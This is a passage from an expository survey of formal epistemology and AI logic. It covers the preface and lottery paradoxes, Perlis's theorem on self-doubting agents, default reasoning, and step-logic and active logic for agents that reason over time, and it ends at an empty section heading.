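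Almeida and Casals list three problems that remain open in 2026, among others: repeated revision, the amount of computation required, and the source of entrenchment orderings. AGM requires such an ordering but offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users or data. They also find that few working systems yet combine AGM's principles with efficient programming. Their examples include the software library Tweety and tools for repairing ontologies, the large structured vocabularies used in fields such as medicine. They suggest treating AGM as the specification and older methods, such as Doyle's, as the implementation. They call this a design hypothesis, and nobody has yet systematically compared how the old techniques, the AGM programs and the hybrids perform.

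## Must an agent that knows it makes mistakes contradict itself?

An agent that revises its beliefs as AGM requires has consistent beliefs after every step. But an agent that has corrected itself often has also learned that, at any given time, some of its beliefs are wrong. Once it believes this too, its beliefs cannot all be true. David Makinson noticed the problem twenty years before he helped found AGM, when he was a graduate student reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics.

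### The preface and the lottery

A textbook author thanked his colleagues in the preface and added that the book's errors were not their fault. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) took this remark literally and built a paradox from it. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the statements in a book.

1. The author believes each statement.
2. Readers found errors in her earlier books, whose statements she had also believed. She therefore believes that this book contains at least one error: ¬(s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ … ∧ sₙ).
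3. Each of these n + 1 beliefs is rational.
4. They cannot all be true.

It seems that a rational person can hold beliefs that she knows to be incompatible, which philosophers had commonly dismissed as absurd.

Suppose the book contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the author should expect ten errors. Her statement in the preface that the book contains an error is therefore 99.996% likely to be true. She could make her beliefs consistent by deleting it, but it is more likely to be true than any other statement in the book.

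The philosopher Henry Kyburg had presented a similar paradox at a meeting in 1959. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, reproduces Kyburg's argument, which has these steps:

1. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize.
2. It is rational to accept a statement if its probability is high enough, and 0.999999 is high enough.
3. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999999, so it is rational to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket.
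4. If it is rational to accept each of two statements, it is rational to accept their conjunction.
5. It is therefore rational to accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts step 1.

Raising the threshold does not help. Loui (1986), in *Real Rules of Inference*, points out that if an agent accepts every statement with a probability above 1 − ε, a lottery with more than 1/ε tickets will still lead it to contradict itself.

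In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven describes the dispute as a conflict between three principles. According to the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a statement if and only if it is rational to give it a probability above some threshold just short of 1. The conjunction principle is Kyburg's step 4, and the no-contradictions principle rules out rational belief in a contradiction. The lottery shows that at least one of these principles is false, although each looks obvious by itself.

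### Israel's argument and the missing list

Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, raised the problem for machines. He argued that any sensible reasoner believes that some of its beliefs are false, which guarantees that its beliefs are inconsistent. Chan (1992) explains in *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox* that most non-monotonic logics would then yield no default conclusions, because none could pass their consistency test.

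Israel's sentence can be written as

∃x (Bel(x) ∧ False(x))

which means that there is something the agent believes that is false. In 1986, Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, showed that this sentence does not produce a formal contradiction as easily as Israel thought. Suppose an agent has just three beliefs: that the museum closes on Mondays, that Sweden is in Europe, and Israel's sentence. To contradict itself, it would have to infer that these three statements are not all true. But for that it needs the premise that they are its *only* beliefs, and this premise would be a fourth belief, which the list leaves out.

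The agent's beliefs are therefore consistent in the sense that they would all be true in some situation, one where "Bel" also applies to a falsehood that the agent does not actually believe. The opposite belief, that everything one believes is true, is often more dangerous. Perlis notes that it frequently makes an agent inconsistent if the agent can refer to its own sentences and infer "I believe x" from x.

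To repair Israel's argument, Perlis needed a set of beliefs that an agent can list and has good reason to think contains a mistake. He chose the conclusions the agent has drawn by default.

### When a guess counts as a belief

Perlis uses his definition of belief to answer the objection that "Tweety flies" is only a guess and that guesses are allowed to conflict. In his sense, an agent believes a statement if it is willing to use it as a step when reasoning about plans of action. Someone who walks back to where she parked, without making other arrangements, believes that her car is still there, even if she admits that she is not certain. If she first checks the bus timetable in case the car is missing, she believes only that it is probably there.

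The definition applies only when other things are equal. A smoker may believe that smoking is dangerous and still smoke, but the belief would influence him if his twelve-year-old niece wanted to start. Perlis conceded that he could not make the definition precise, but it explains why conflicts between guesses matter. A person can recognise evidence both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not, but cannot use both conclusions in the same plan.

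Perlis then divided default reasoning into three parts, which he called oracles, jumps and fixes. Before an agent concludes that Tweety flies, it has to establish that nothing it knows rules this out. Since no algorithm can do this in general, Perlis imagined the agent consulting an oracle. The default rule then supports the conclusion that Tweety tentatively flies. The jump is the unsound step, in which the agent drops the word "tentatively" and treats "Tweety flies" as true. If the agent then learns that Tweety is an ostrich, it needs a fix. It has to notice that it has reached two conflicting conclusions, suppress the first, and record that Tweety is not a typical bird.

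The main default logics of the time had no fixes, because they kept no record of their earlier conclusions when the axioms changed. Perlis compared the result to a person who announces that Tweety can fly, learns that Tweety is an ostrich, and then has no idea why she said he could fly. An agent that learns from its errors has to remember its earlier conclusions and know that its jumps are sometimes wrong.

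### Socratic and recollective reasoners

Perlis turned these two abilities into definitions. Let B₁, …, Bₙ be the conclusions an agent has drawn by default so far, let b₁, …, bₙ be its names for them, and let Dflt(x) mean that x is one of its default conclusions.

- An agent is Socratic if it believes ∃x (Dflt(x) ∧ Bel(x) ∧ False(x)), which means that at least one default conclusion it still believes is false. It must also believe, for every statement α, that if "α" is false then not-α.
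- An agent is recollective if it believes a complete list of its default conclusions: ∀x (Dflt(x) ↔ (x = b₁ ∨ … ∨ x = bₙ)). For each conclusion on the list, it either still believes the conclusion and believes that it does, or has withdrawn the conclusion and believes that it no longer believes it.

His theorem is that no agent that is both Socratic and recollective can be consistent. The proof uses ordinary classical logic:

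1. Because the agent is Socratic, it believes that some default conclusion is false and that it still believes this conclusion.
2. Because it is recollective, it believes that its default conclusions are exactly b₁, …, bₙ. So it infers that one of these is false and that it still believes that one.
3. It can cross off every conclusion it has withdrawn, since it believes that it no longer believes those. Renumber the remaining conclusions b₁, …, bₖ. The agent infers that one of these is false.
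4. By the second part of the Socratic condition, it infers ¬(B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₖ).
5. But it still believes each of B₁, …, Bₖ, so it also infers B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₖ, which contradicts line 4.

If the agent has withdrawn all its default conclusions, no candidates remain at line 3, and the contradiction appears there. Perlis calls an agent quandaried if it believes that an explicit finite list of its own beliefs contains a falsehood, as the agent does at line 4. The proof does not assume that any of the default conclusions is false, so an agent could be right about every bird it had considered and still be inconsistent because it expected to have made a mistake.

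Perlis describes a zookeeper with written records of 1,000 North American birds, all apparently in good health. For each bird, he concludes by default that it can fly. He also knows that such records usually contain a few errors, so he believes at least one of the 1,000 cannot fly. If Fᵢ means "bird i can fly", he believes each of F₁, F₂, …, F₁₀₀₀, and also ¬(F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ F₁₀₀₀). According to Perlis, the zookeeper's conduct shows both kinds of belief. He will not leave any cage open and sees no reason to call the vet to any particular bird, but because he thinks some of the birds are ill, he worries when the vet is late for work.

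The zookeeper's contradiction is harder to fix than the one about Tweety because all 1,000 of his conclusions are equally suspect, whereas the news that Tweety was an ostrich showed which conclusion to withdraw. Perlis suggests that the agent could undo its jumps and treat the conclusions as tentative again. But if the zookeeper does this for every bird, he has no beliefs left about whether any particular bird can fly. Finding one sick bird and correcting the record doesn't help much either. If each record is 99% reliable, he should still expect about nine or ten more errors, so he is immediately quandaried again.

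### Believing each without believing all

Kyburg rejected the conjunction principle, and jokingly called insistence on it "conjunctivitis". He held that it is rational to believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose. As Loui describes Kyburg's system, an agent accepts whatever follows from any single statement it accepts, but not always what follows from two of them together. Under these rules, the zookeeper could keep all 1,001 beliefs without ever deriving a contradiction.

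This is a serious drawback, because most useful inferences combine premises. Even modus ponens can fail. Imagine ten equally likely cases. In eight, a parcel is on the van and arrives today. In the ninth, it is on the van but does not arrive today, and in the tenth, it is not on the van and does not arrive today. "The parcel is on the van" is true in nine cases, and so is "if it is on the van, it arrives today". But "the parcel arrives today" is true in only eight, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 would accept both premises but not the conclusion.

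Reasoning by cases fails too, as Makinson notes. Suppose eleven people are in a room. Nine are Swiss and speak both French and German, one foreigner speaks only French, and another speaks only German. Then 90% of the French speakers are Swiss, and so are 90% of the German speakers, but only 82% of those who speak French or German are Swiss. Makinson and James Hawthorne conjectured in 2007 that a short list of rules covered all the reasoning that remains valid despite such failures. Two years later, Paris and Simmonds refuted the conjecture by finding an infinite family of further rules.

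An agent that could never combine its beliefs could hardly plan a journey with one connection. Makinson proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, with the agent tracking the possible error whenever it uses the rule. The probability that a conjunction is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false. The conjunction of ten statements that are each 99% probable is therefore at least 90% probable, but for a hundred such statements the guaranteed minimum is zero. The zookeeper could safely plan his morning around ten birds without believing anything about all 1,000, though he would need at least a rough idea of how reliable each belief is.

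Perlis objects that restricting the rules does not remove the conflict. The zookeeper's beliefs still cannot all be true, and an intelligent agent should be able to notice this. He calls such an agent quasi-consistent because its beliefs imply a contradiction in classical logic but include no direct one. He doesn't consider this a weakness, because the agent can recognise that a contradiction follows, judge it impossible, and attribute it to an error somewhere among its beliefs.

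### Using probabilities instead of beliefs

An agent that has only degrees of belief avoids both paradoxes. The author can give each statement in her book a probability of 0.99 and the statement in her preface a probability of 0.99996, and these probabilities are coherent. Chan uses this approach to argue that the zookeeper need not be inconsistent.

In Chan's version, the zoo has ten eagles. A laboratory reports that some of them have a virus and cannot fly, but it has mixed up the blood samples and does not know which ones. Let p be the probability that a particular eagle is sick, and let keeping an eagle in the zoo be worth 1. A sick eagle stays even if its cage door is open, but a healthy one escapes. Closing the door therefore has an expected value 1 − p higher than leaving it open. The keeper should close the door unless he is certain that the eagle is sick, so a closed door does not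 show that he believes it is healthy.

Now suppose a sick eagle will die if the door is closed and recover if it is open, and let u be the value of the eagle's health. The advantage of closing the door becomes

(1 − p) − pu

If u is 20 and p is 0.1, this is −1.1, so the keeper should open the door even though he is 90% sure that the eagle is healthy and will fly away. People's actions depend on the stakes as well as on their beliefs, so someone applying Perlis's test can mistake caution for belief. Perlis himself describes a detective who is right to be wary of each of ten suspects, although nine may be innocent.

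Chan's objection weakens the zookeeper example but not the theorem, which applies to any agent that asserts its default conclusions outright. Chan replies to the theorem that a rational agent need only be "weakly Socratic", which means believing that some of its default conclusions are *possibly* or *probably* false, a belief compatible with all its others. But an agent that accepts "this bird can fly" at 99% probability has no obvious reason to refuse "at least one of these 1,000 birds cannot fly" at 99.996%. If high probability is enough for belief, the weakly Socratic agent must decline to believe the statement for which it has the best evidence.

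Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, also holds that the author can avoid inconsistency. But he describes the author as thinking it highly probable both that *everything* in the book is true and that the book contains errors. Makinson's author does not need the first opinion, which would be absurd for a book of 1,000 statements that are each 99% probable.

The agent could give up flat belief and use only probabilities, but 1,000 statements can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and without further assumptions the agent needs a probability for each one. It can avoid nearly all this work by assuming that the statements are independent, but then it is treating an uncertain assumption as true. Loui cites a related complaint by the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman that if only tautologies can be certain, an agent may not reason logically about the real world at all. Israel (1994),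 in *Commentary on Kyburg*, notes that Kyburg had argued for almost three decades that a good theory of our mental lives must include full belief.

### Marking guesses as guesses

The computer scientist Jane Terry Nutter wanted machines to keep the word "tentatively" that Perlis's agent drops in the jump. Nutter (1982), in *Defaults Revisited Or "Tell Me If You're Guessing"*, gives the example of a medical program. A treatment usually works very well for certain symptoms but always kills the patient in exceptional cases. A program that has not found out whether a patient is exceptional should not flatly recommend the treatment, but if the symptoms can also be fatal, it should not stay silent either. It should report that the treatment *presumably* helps, so the doctor knows to ask further questions.

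Nutter (1983), in *Default Reasoning Using Monotonic Logic*, adds an operator for "presumably" to classical logic. If Q follows from premises and at least one of them carries the operator, the agent may infer "presumably Q". "Presumably, presumably Q" reduces to "presumably Q". The rules are sound and the logic is monotonic, so the agent keeps "presumably Tweety flies" even after learning that Tweety is an ostrich. It can add "Tweety does not fly" without contradiction, because "presumably Tweety flies" means only that there is some reason to think Tweety flies.

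This also blocks Perlis's theorem. The zookeeper can believe that bird 1 presumably flies, that bird 2 presumably flies, and so on, while believing flatly that at least one of them does not. However, Nutter designed the operator so that it does not depend on how many uncertain premises an inference uses. From 1,000 statements of the form "presumably bird i flies", the agent can therefore infer "presumably all 1,000 birds fly". If the birds are independent and each has a 99% chance of being able to fly, the probability that they all can is about 0.00004.

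The marks also give the agent no guidance once it has concluded both "presumably P" and "presumably not-P". Nutter admits this limit of her logic, although other parts of a program could use the conflict as a signal to investigate. An agent that has to act before it can investigate must still choose which presumption to rely on. Perlis argues that the chosen presumption then becomes a belief in his sense, and that the marks only hide the inconsistency. This criticism is fair for an agent that ignores its own marks when it acts. But a doctor who reads "presumably" and orders another test has used the mark, and the program was right to include it.

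### Suspending judgement

A defender of consistency can refuse to believe anything that leads to a contradiction. This seems natural in the lottery, where many people would say that they do not *believe* their ticket will lose, only that it almost certainly will. Loui describes a rule by the philosopher Keith Lehrer that gives this result. The rule applies to any set of statements that cannot all be true given the agent's evidence, but that would stop conflicting if any one were removed. The agent may accept a statement in the set only if it is more probable than each of the others. The statements "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on form such a set, and they are all equally probable, so the agent accepts none of them.

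Kyburg replied in 1963 that anyone who reserves judgement until she is certain will have almost no beliefs about the world. Lehrer's rule was meant to be less demanding, but Douven and Williamson argue in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (2006) that a broad class of such formal solutions ends up requiring a probability of 1. A simple case suggests why. Suppose a bird has a 99% chance of being able to fly, the same as the chance that a ball drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls is not number 1. If a rule uses only probabilities and logical relations, and doesn't allow us to accept "the ball is not number 1", it is hard to see how it could allow us to accept "the bird can fly".

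Another option is to accept the statements one at a time. Gilbert Harman held that once an agent accepts a statement, it may condition on it, which changes the probabilities of the others. With a threshold of 0.99 and a million tickets, the agent can accept that ticket 1 will lose, then that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Each acceptance makes the remaining tickets more likely to win. When 99 are left, each has slightly less than a 99% chance of losing, and the agent has to stop. Its beliefs are consistent, but it has ruled out 999,901 tickets only because it happened to consider them first. Douven's *The Sequential Lottery Paradox* shows that combining Harman's principle with a rule of accepting highly probable statements leads to another paradox.

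What an agent accepts could instead depend on the question it is trying to answer, as Isaac Levi proposed. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, prove several theorems against requiring an agent to accept the same things whatever the question. An agent might answer no when asked whether ticket 7 will win, but suspend judgement when asked which ticket will win. This plausibly describes how people talk, but it is less convenient for a zookeeper who has to settle several questions on the same morning, such as which cages to close and whether to call the vet.

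Perlis examined how the default logics of his day handle the zoo example. Reiter's default logic stays consistent when the zookeeper adds that at least one of the 1,000 birds cannot fly, but the theory then has 1,000 extensions, each with a different bird as the only exception. A credulous agent accepts one extension and so concludes that one particular bird cannot fly, without any evidence against that bird. A sceptical agent draws no conclusion about any particular bird, but it concludes that exactly one cannot fly, when it only has reason to believe that at least one cannot.

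Circumscription, a method by the computer scientist John McCarthy that assumes as few exceptions as the facts allow, has a similar problem. If the agent knows only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies. Perlis proved that the agent can no longer conclude this if it also learns that *some* bird does not fly, because that bird could be Tweety. An agent that knows ostriches exist would therefore be unable to conclude that the bird in front of it flies.

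Chan prefers the credulous approach because it gives the agent more conclusions to act on. If exactly one of ten eagles is sick and the agent picks one at random as the sick one, it has a 10% chance of being right about all ten and a 90% chance of being right about eight, for an average of 8.2. But an agent that believes every eagle can fly will always be right about nine. If that agent also believes, correctly, that one eagle is sick, its beliefs are inconsistent but more accurate on average than the consistent agent's.

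The sceptical agent makes no mistakes about particular eagles only because it has no opinions about them. For an agent that has to act, nine correct beliefs and one false one are often more useful than no beliefs at all. But that agent can't safely reason with unrestricted classical logic, because it could then prove from its beliefs about ten eagles that the Moon is hollow.

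## What is a contradiction for an agent that reasons in time?

An agent with contradictory beliefs can prove any claim, such as that the Moon is hollow, in two steps. But each step takes time, and the agent may notice the contradiction and remove it before finishing the proof. The usual definition of consistency ignores this possibility because it covers everything that follows from a set of beliefs, whether or not the agent has derived it.

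### Four cases

Suppose Ana has a library book to return on Saturday. Her beliefs about the library could conflict, or seem to, in four ways.

| Case | What Ana believes | Inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | On Monday, that the library opens on Saturday. On Tuesday, after reading a notice, that it does not. | No |
| Hidden contradiction | That the library opens on Saturday, that it closes on public holidays, and that Saturday is a public holiday. She has not put these together. | Yes |
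| Unnoticed direct contradiction | That the library opens on Saturday and that it does not. She never thinks of both at once. | Yes |
| Noticed contradiction | The same two beliefs, and also that they conflict. | Yes |

Ana's change of mind is not inconsistent. Consistency applies to the beliefs an agent holds at one moment, and on each day her beliefs could all be true together. Her Monday and Tuesday beliefs contradict each other only when combined, and she never held them all at once. She was wrong on one of the two days, since the library either opens that Saturday or doesn't. Other changes of mind involve no error. If she believes on Monday that it is raining and on Tuesday that it is not, she may be right both times.

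In the other three cases Ana's beliefs are inconsistent, and classical logic treats these cases alike. But they differ in how much work she has to do to find the contradiction. She can find a direct contradiction by looking through her beliefs for a statement and its negation, but to find a hidden contradiction she has to derive consequences until two of them contradict each other. Once she has noticed a contradiction, she has a new belief about her own beliefs, and she can reason from that.

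Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, recommend a quick search for contradictions. Before their agent accepts P, it checks whether not-P is already on its list of beliefs, without trying to work out whether not-P follows from them. They admit that this may let in more contradictions, but they still prefer it because nobody can keep a large body of beliefs consistent in practice.

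### Belief sets instead of a final tray

Logicians usually study the complete set of theorems that follow from some axioms. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare this set to a tray that each theorem drops into when somebody proves it. Logicians ask whether a statement ends up in the tray, but not whether a reasoner could get it there by a given step.

In 1990 they proposed step-logic, which describes a sequence of belief sets instead. The agent starts at step 0 with no beliefs. At each later step, its beliefs are the observations that arrive at that step, together with whatever its rules produce in a single application from the beliefs of the step before. Brody and Perlis, in *Diasynchronic Logic*, give a small example of how such a set grows, starting from three beliefs that the agent already has:

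- Step 0: p, p → q, q → r
- Step 1: p, p → q, q → r, q
- Step 2: p, p → q, q → r, q, r

The belief r follows from the beliefs at step 0, but the agent doesn't hold it until step 2. Conclusions drawn from a contradiction would also spread only one step at a time, which gives the agent a chance to stop them. *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, a short introduction by the University of Maryland group that developed these systems, suggests thinking of a step as perhaps a tenth of a second.

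The agent also knows what time it is. At step 5 it believes Now(5), and at step 6 it drops this and believes Now(6). In their essay on commonsense reasoning, Anderson and colleagues describe an agent that has a lunch appointment at noon and believes "if it is now 11:45, walk". This belief has no effect until 11:45, when the agent gains the missing premise. One second later, it concludes that it should walk. Ordinary logics of time can express that 11:45 comes before noon, but in them the present does not move forward during a proof.

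The agent must drop Now(5) at step 6, so it cannot keep everything it has concluded. In step-logic a belief lasts to the next step only if a rule carries it forward, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call inheritance. Their rule carries forward every belief except the current time and the two sides of a contradiction that the agent has just noticed. The agent's present beliefs are therefore only some of the statements it has proved, and it can lose a belief through its ordinary rules of inference.

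This brings inference and belief revision much closer together than they are in AGM. Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, who had by then renamed their systems active logics, argue in *Active Logics* that inference itself is a kind of belief revision. When an agent works out Q, it learns something, much as it would by seeing that Q.

Schwartz (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning as a Temporal Activity*, also gives each input and each inference its own time step, but he puts the procedure for revising beliefs in a controller built for the particular application, separate from a general-purpose logic. The Maryland group objects to such divisions, including the one in Doyle's truth maintenance system, because settling a conflict about birds takes the same knowledge of birds as any other reasoning about them.

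### Knowing what one did not believe a moment ago

A default such as "birds usually fly" depends on what the agent does not believe, so the agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs. In step-logic, K(5, P) means "I believed P at step 5". The agent can verify this by searching the finite list of its beliefs at that step, so it avoids the consistency check that makes Reiter's defaults impossible to compute in general.

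However, the agent cannot finish this check within the step it is checking. Suppose that at step 5 it looks through its beliefs, doesn't find P, and adds "I do not believe P now" to the same set. This changes the set it was describing. The new sentence was also missing when the agent looked, so a complete description would have had to list that sentence as something the agent did not believe. There are infinitely many sentences that the agent does not believe at step 5, and recording them all would make its belief set infinite.

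Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis therefore let the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs lag by one step. At step 6 the agent can believe ¬K(5, P), "I did not believe P at step 5". It forms such beliefs only about sentences that already occur somewhere in its beliefs, for example as part of an "if … then" statement, so their number stays finite. Because each of these beliefs refers to a specific step, ¬K(5, P) remains true even if the agent comes to believe P at step 9.

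The lag can itself cause a contradiction. In an example from Robert Moore, someone reasons that he would know if he had a brother, that he doesn't know of one, and that he therefore has none. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis programmed an agent to reason this way and also gave it two other beliefs, such as that its parents have two sons and that if they do, it has a brother. One step later, the agent concludes that it has a brother and correctly records that it did not believe this a moment before. From that record it concludes at the next step that it has no brother. The contradiction arises without any new observation, because the agent was reasoning from a slightly outdated record of its own beliefs. Two steps later, it keeps only the belief that it has a brother.

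Each step-logic comes with a second theory that describes the agent from outside. The agent's beliefs may be inconsistent, but the outside theory has to be consistent. "At step 5 the agent believes that Tweety flies" and "at step 5 the agent believes that Tweety does not fly" can both be true, because both are statements about the agent's beliefs rather than about Tweety. For the simplest agent, which derives only logical truths, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis report a proof that the outside theory determines exactly what the agent believes at every step.

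They also proved that their most elaborate agent stays consistent at every step if all its observations are logical truths that do not mention the current time. Its rules alone therefore cannot produce a contradiction. But an agent that knows only logical truths could not help a library visitor or a birdwatcher, and its designers wanted to study what happens when it starts with beliefs that might be false.

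### Tweety, step by step

Let B stand for "Tweety is a bird", O for "Tweety is an ostrich" and F for "Tweety flies". The agent has the rule O → ¬F, and for every time t it has the default

(B ∧ Now(t) ∧ ¬K(t − 1, ¬F)) → F

In words, if Tweety is a bird and I did not believe a moment ago that Tweety does not fly, then Tweety flies. Applying the 1990 rules to these beliefs by hand gives the following trace, which omits routine entries such as the changing clock.

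| Step | What happens | The agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It learns B, O → ¬F and the default. | Consistent |
| 2 | It records that it did not believe ¬F at step 1. | Consistent |
| 3 | It concludes F by default. | Consistent |
| 4 | It observes O. | Hidden contradiction |
| 5 | It concludes ¬F from O, and still believes F. | Unnoticed direct contradiction |
| 6 | It adds Contra(5, F, ¬F). | Noticed contradiction |
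| 7 | It inherits neither F nor ¬F, but derives ¬F again from O. | Consistent |

Contra(5, F, ¬F) means that the agent believed both F and ¬F at step 5. It still believes both at step 6, because it carries them forward in the same step that it notices the conflict. At step 7 it inherits neither, but it still believes O and O → ¬F, and ¬F follows from them. The default that would let it conclude F again no longer applies, because the agent would have needed to record at step 6 that it had not believed ¬F at step 5, when in fact it had.

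The agent believes F at step 3 and ¬F at step 7, and its beliefs are consistent at both steps. Its three belief sets in between are inconsistent, but it doesn't derive claims about unrelated subjects, such as the Moon, from them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call such an agent eventually consistent, meaning that after some step all its belief sets are consistent.

But the repair is fragile. Suppose we rewrite the default in a classically equivalent form, "if it is now time t, then if Tweety is a bird and I did not believe ¬F at t − 1, it flies". In step-logic, the agent can now use the clock at step 2 to derive "if Tweety is a bird and I did not believe ¬F at step 1, it flies". That sentence doesn't mention the current time, so the agent inherits it indefinitely. It will always be true that the agent did not believe ¬F at step 1, so the agent keeps deriving F even though it knows that Tweety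 is an ostrich. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis found this problem in the brother example and had no general solution.

### Choosing which belief to keep

At step 7 the agent gave up the right belief, but ¬F survived only because the agent could derive it again, not because the agent had weighed the evidence. If the report that Tweety was an ostrich had been false, ¬F would have survived in the same way. If the agent had started with "all birds fly" instead of the default, it would have derived both F and ¬F again at every step, and could not have recovered without re-examining its premises.

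An earlier program by the group labeled each belief as observed or deduced. *Memory, Reason, and Time* (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991) describes a reasoner with a large long-term memory and a short-term memory that holds only four items in the Tweety example. The program detects a contradiction only when both sides are in short-term memory, so a direct contradiction could remain in long-term memory for years. Once "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" are both in short-term memory, the program can check their labels. It might favor observations over deductions, and recent observations over older ones. These preferences are sensible, but the first does not settle the Tweety example, because the program deduced both conclusions. It would have to trace them back to the observations behind them.

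Later versions do look further back. *Handling Uncertainty with Active Logic* (Anderson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that, on finding both P and not-P, stops using either as a premise. It also distrusts the beliefs it derived them from and anything it has concluded from them. Then it reasons about these beliefs and may reinstate some. It doesn't automatically prefer the newest information. Suppose it believes that Tweety is yellow and then sees a photograph of a green Tweety. If it knows the photograph was taken in green light, it can reject the photograph and keep its old belief.

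In *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, Goldberg and Perlis go further and have the agent repair the faulty rule. Their agent believes that all mollusks have shells, that cephalopods (such as squid and octopuses) are mollusks, and that cephalopods have no shells. Within two steps of learning that Steve is a cephalopod, it concludes both that he has a shell and that he doesn't. It distrusts both conclusions and changes "all mollusks have shells" to "mollusks have shells unless there is information against it".

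The repair takes several more steps, because the agent derives both conclusions again before the change takes full effect. When asked at step 5 whether it believes that Steve has a shell, it answers yes and no, with a reason for each, and then distrusts both answers. By step 8 it has settled on the conclusion that Steve has no shell. It prefers this conclusion because it came from the narrower category, and a narrow category often marks an exception to a rule about a wider one.

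The preference for narrow categories works well for Steve only because Goldberg and Perlis assume that the agent is right to classify him as a cephalopod. It would not help Ana decide between a library notice and a librarian who contradicts it. In the essay on commonsense reasoning, Anderson and colleagues accept that there is no general method for choosing between P and not-P, and that an agent may have to stay uncertain. An agent using active logic can notice a conflict and reason about it, but it still needs to know something about birds, photographs or librarians to resolve it.

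An agent that reasons in time sometimes shouldn't try to resolve a contradiction. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use the melodrama in which Dudley has to rescue Nell from the path of a train. If Dudley discovers a contradiction in his beliefs on the way, he may do best to put it aside, since the train keeps getting closer while he works on it.

### How the world seems to Fred

The trace shows what an agent does with contradictory beliefs but not what those beliefs mean taken together. In classical logic, we interpret a set of beliefs through the situations in which they are all true, and an inconsistent set has no such situations. In 2008, Anderson and colleagues set out to give active logic an interpretation that avoids this problem, on the principle that a set of beliefs seems consistent to an agent until the agent notices that it is not.

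Their example is Fred, who has three beliefs about John:

- If John is from the Midwest, he is unhappy: M → ¬H.
- John is from the Midwest: M.
- John is happy: H.

Fred has never considered these beliefs together. Anderson and colleagues describe how the world seems to him with an apperception function ("apperception" meaning awareness of one's own beliefs). The function attaches numbers to occurrences of basic sentences, and H with one number counts as a different sentence from H with another. If it changes only the H in the conditional, Fred's beliefs become M → ¬H¹, M and H. These can all be true together when H is true and H¹ is false. It is as if Fred had not realized that the "happy" in his generalization and the "happy" in his opinion of John were the same.

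Whatever the beliefs are, some apperception function makes them consistent. In the extreme case, it gives a different number to every occurrence of every basic sentence. No numbered sentence then occurs twice, so each can be true or false independently of the rest.

The next definition specifies what an agent may conclude about the world in one step:

1. Choose an apperception function that makes the agent's beliefs about the world consistent.
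2. Remove both sides of every direct contradiction, ignoring the numbers.
3. Take any classical consequence of what remains.

Whatever the agent can reach in this way is a one-step active consequence of its beliefs. Conclusions about the agent itself have simpler conditions. For example, Contra(H, t) holds at the next step if the agent believed both H and ¬H at time t. In this version, Contra names only one of the two conflicting beliefs.

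At time t, Fred's contradiction is hidden. With the numbering above, he can infer ¬H¹ and keep H, so at t + 1 he has both. Without the number, the two directly contradict each other. At t + 2 he therefore believes Contra(H, t + 1) and can no longer use either as a premise.

Anderson and colleagues then redefine soundness, calling a rule active-sound if its conclusion is always a one-step active consequence of its premises. When the premises are consistent, the agent may choose the apperception function that changes nothing, which allows every classical consequence. All classically sound rules are therefore active-sound for consistent premises. Since true beliefs are always consistent, an agent whose beliefs about the world are all true can still use every classically sound rule.

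Explosion is classically sound but not active-sound, because Procedure 1–3 always draws its conclusions from a consistent set, and no consistent set implies that it is both raining and not raining. Inferring "the time is not now t" from "the time is now t" would be absurd in classical logic, but it is active-sound because the conclusion is true by the time the agent has drawn it.

An earlier version of the definition failed because it reset all the numbers after each step. Johan Hovold, then a student at Lund University, showed that this brought explosion back. Suppose an agent believes A, A → Q and ¬Q, and let R be any sentence.

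1. The agent treats the A in its first belief as different from the A in A → Q, which makes its beliefs consistent. From ¬Q it infers Q → R, a valid step in classical logic because a conditional with a false first part is true. Then the numbers disappear.
2. Now the agent treats the Q in ¬Q as different from the other Qs. From A, A → Q and Q → R, it infers R.

Each step uses a consistent reading of the beliefs, but the two readings are different, and together they let the agent prove that the Moon is hollow. Anderson and colleagues responded by making the numbers permanent. This blocks the proof, but every number that separates two occurrences of a sentence also prevents useful inferences between them. An agent that numbered everything differently could conclude almost nothing. They suggest that a working program could keep the reset if it lacked the rule that leads from ¬Q to Q → R. They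 give one small set of rules that they consider safe, including modus ponens, but do not settle how many more such a program could have.

Apperception functions are also a slightly odd way to describe Fred. He just hasn't thought about John and the Midwest at the same time; he hasn't confused two kinds of happiness. They fit better when a word is ambiguous. Someone who believes that John is reading and that John is wagging his tail should probably conclude that there are two Johns, and then it is correct to give them different numbers.

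The 2008 theory covers one agent in a world that never changes, and its language for describing that world has no "all" or "some". The fixed world is a serious restriction for a logic about time. An agent can reasonably carry forward the belief that it is raining for five minutes but not for a day, while a belief about a mountain's position can last much longer. A single rule of inheritance cannot treat both correctly. Also, when Fred notices that his two beliefs about John's happiness conflict, the theory removes both without determining which he should take back.

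### Is it a fault to disagree with one's earlier self?

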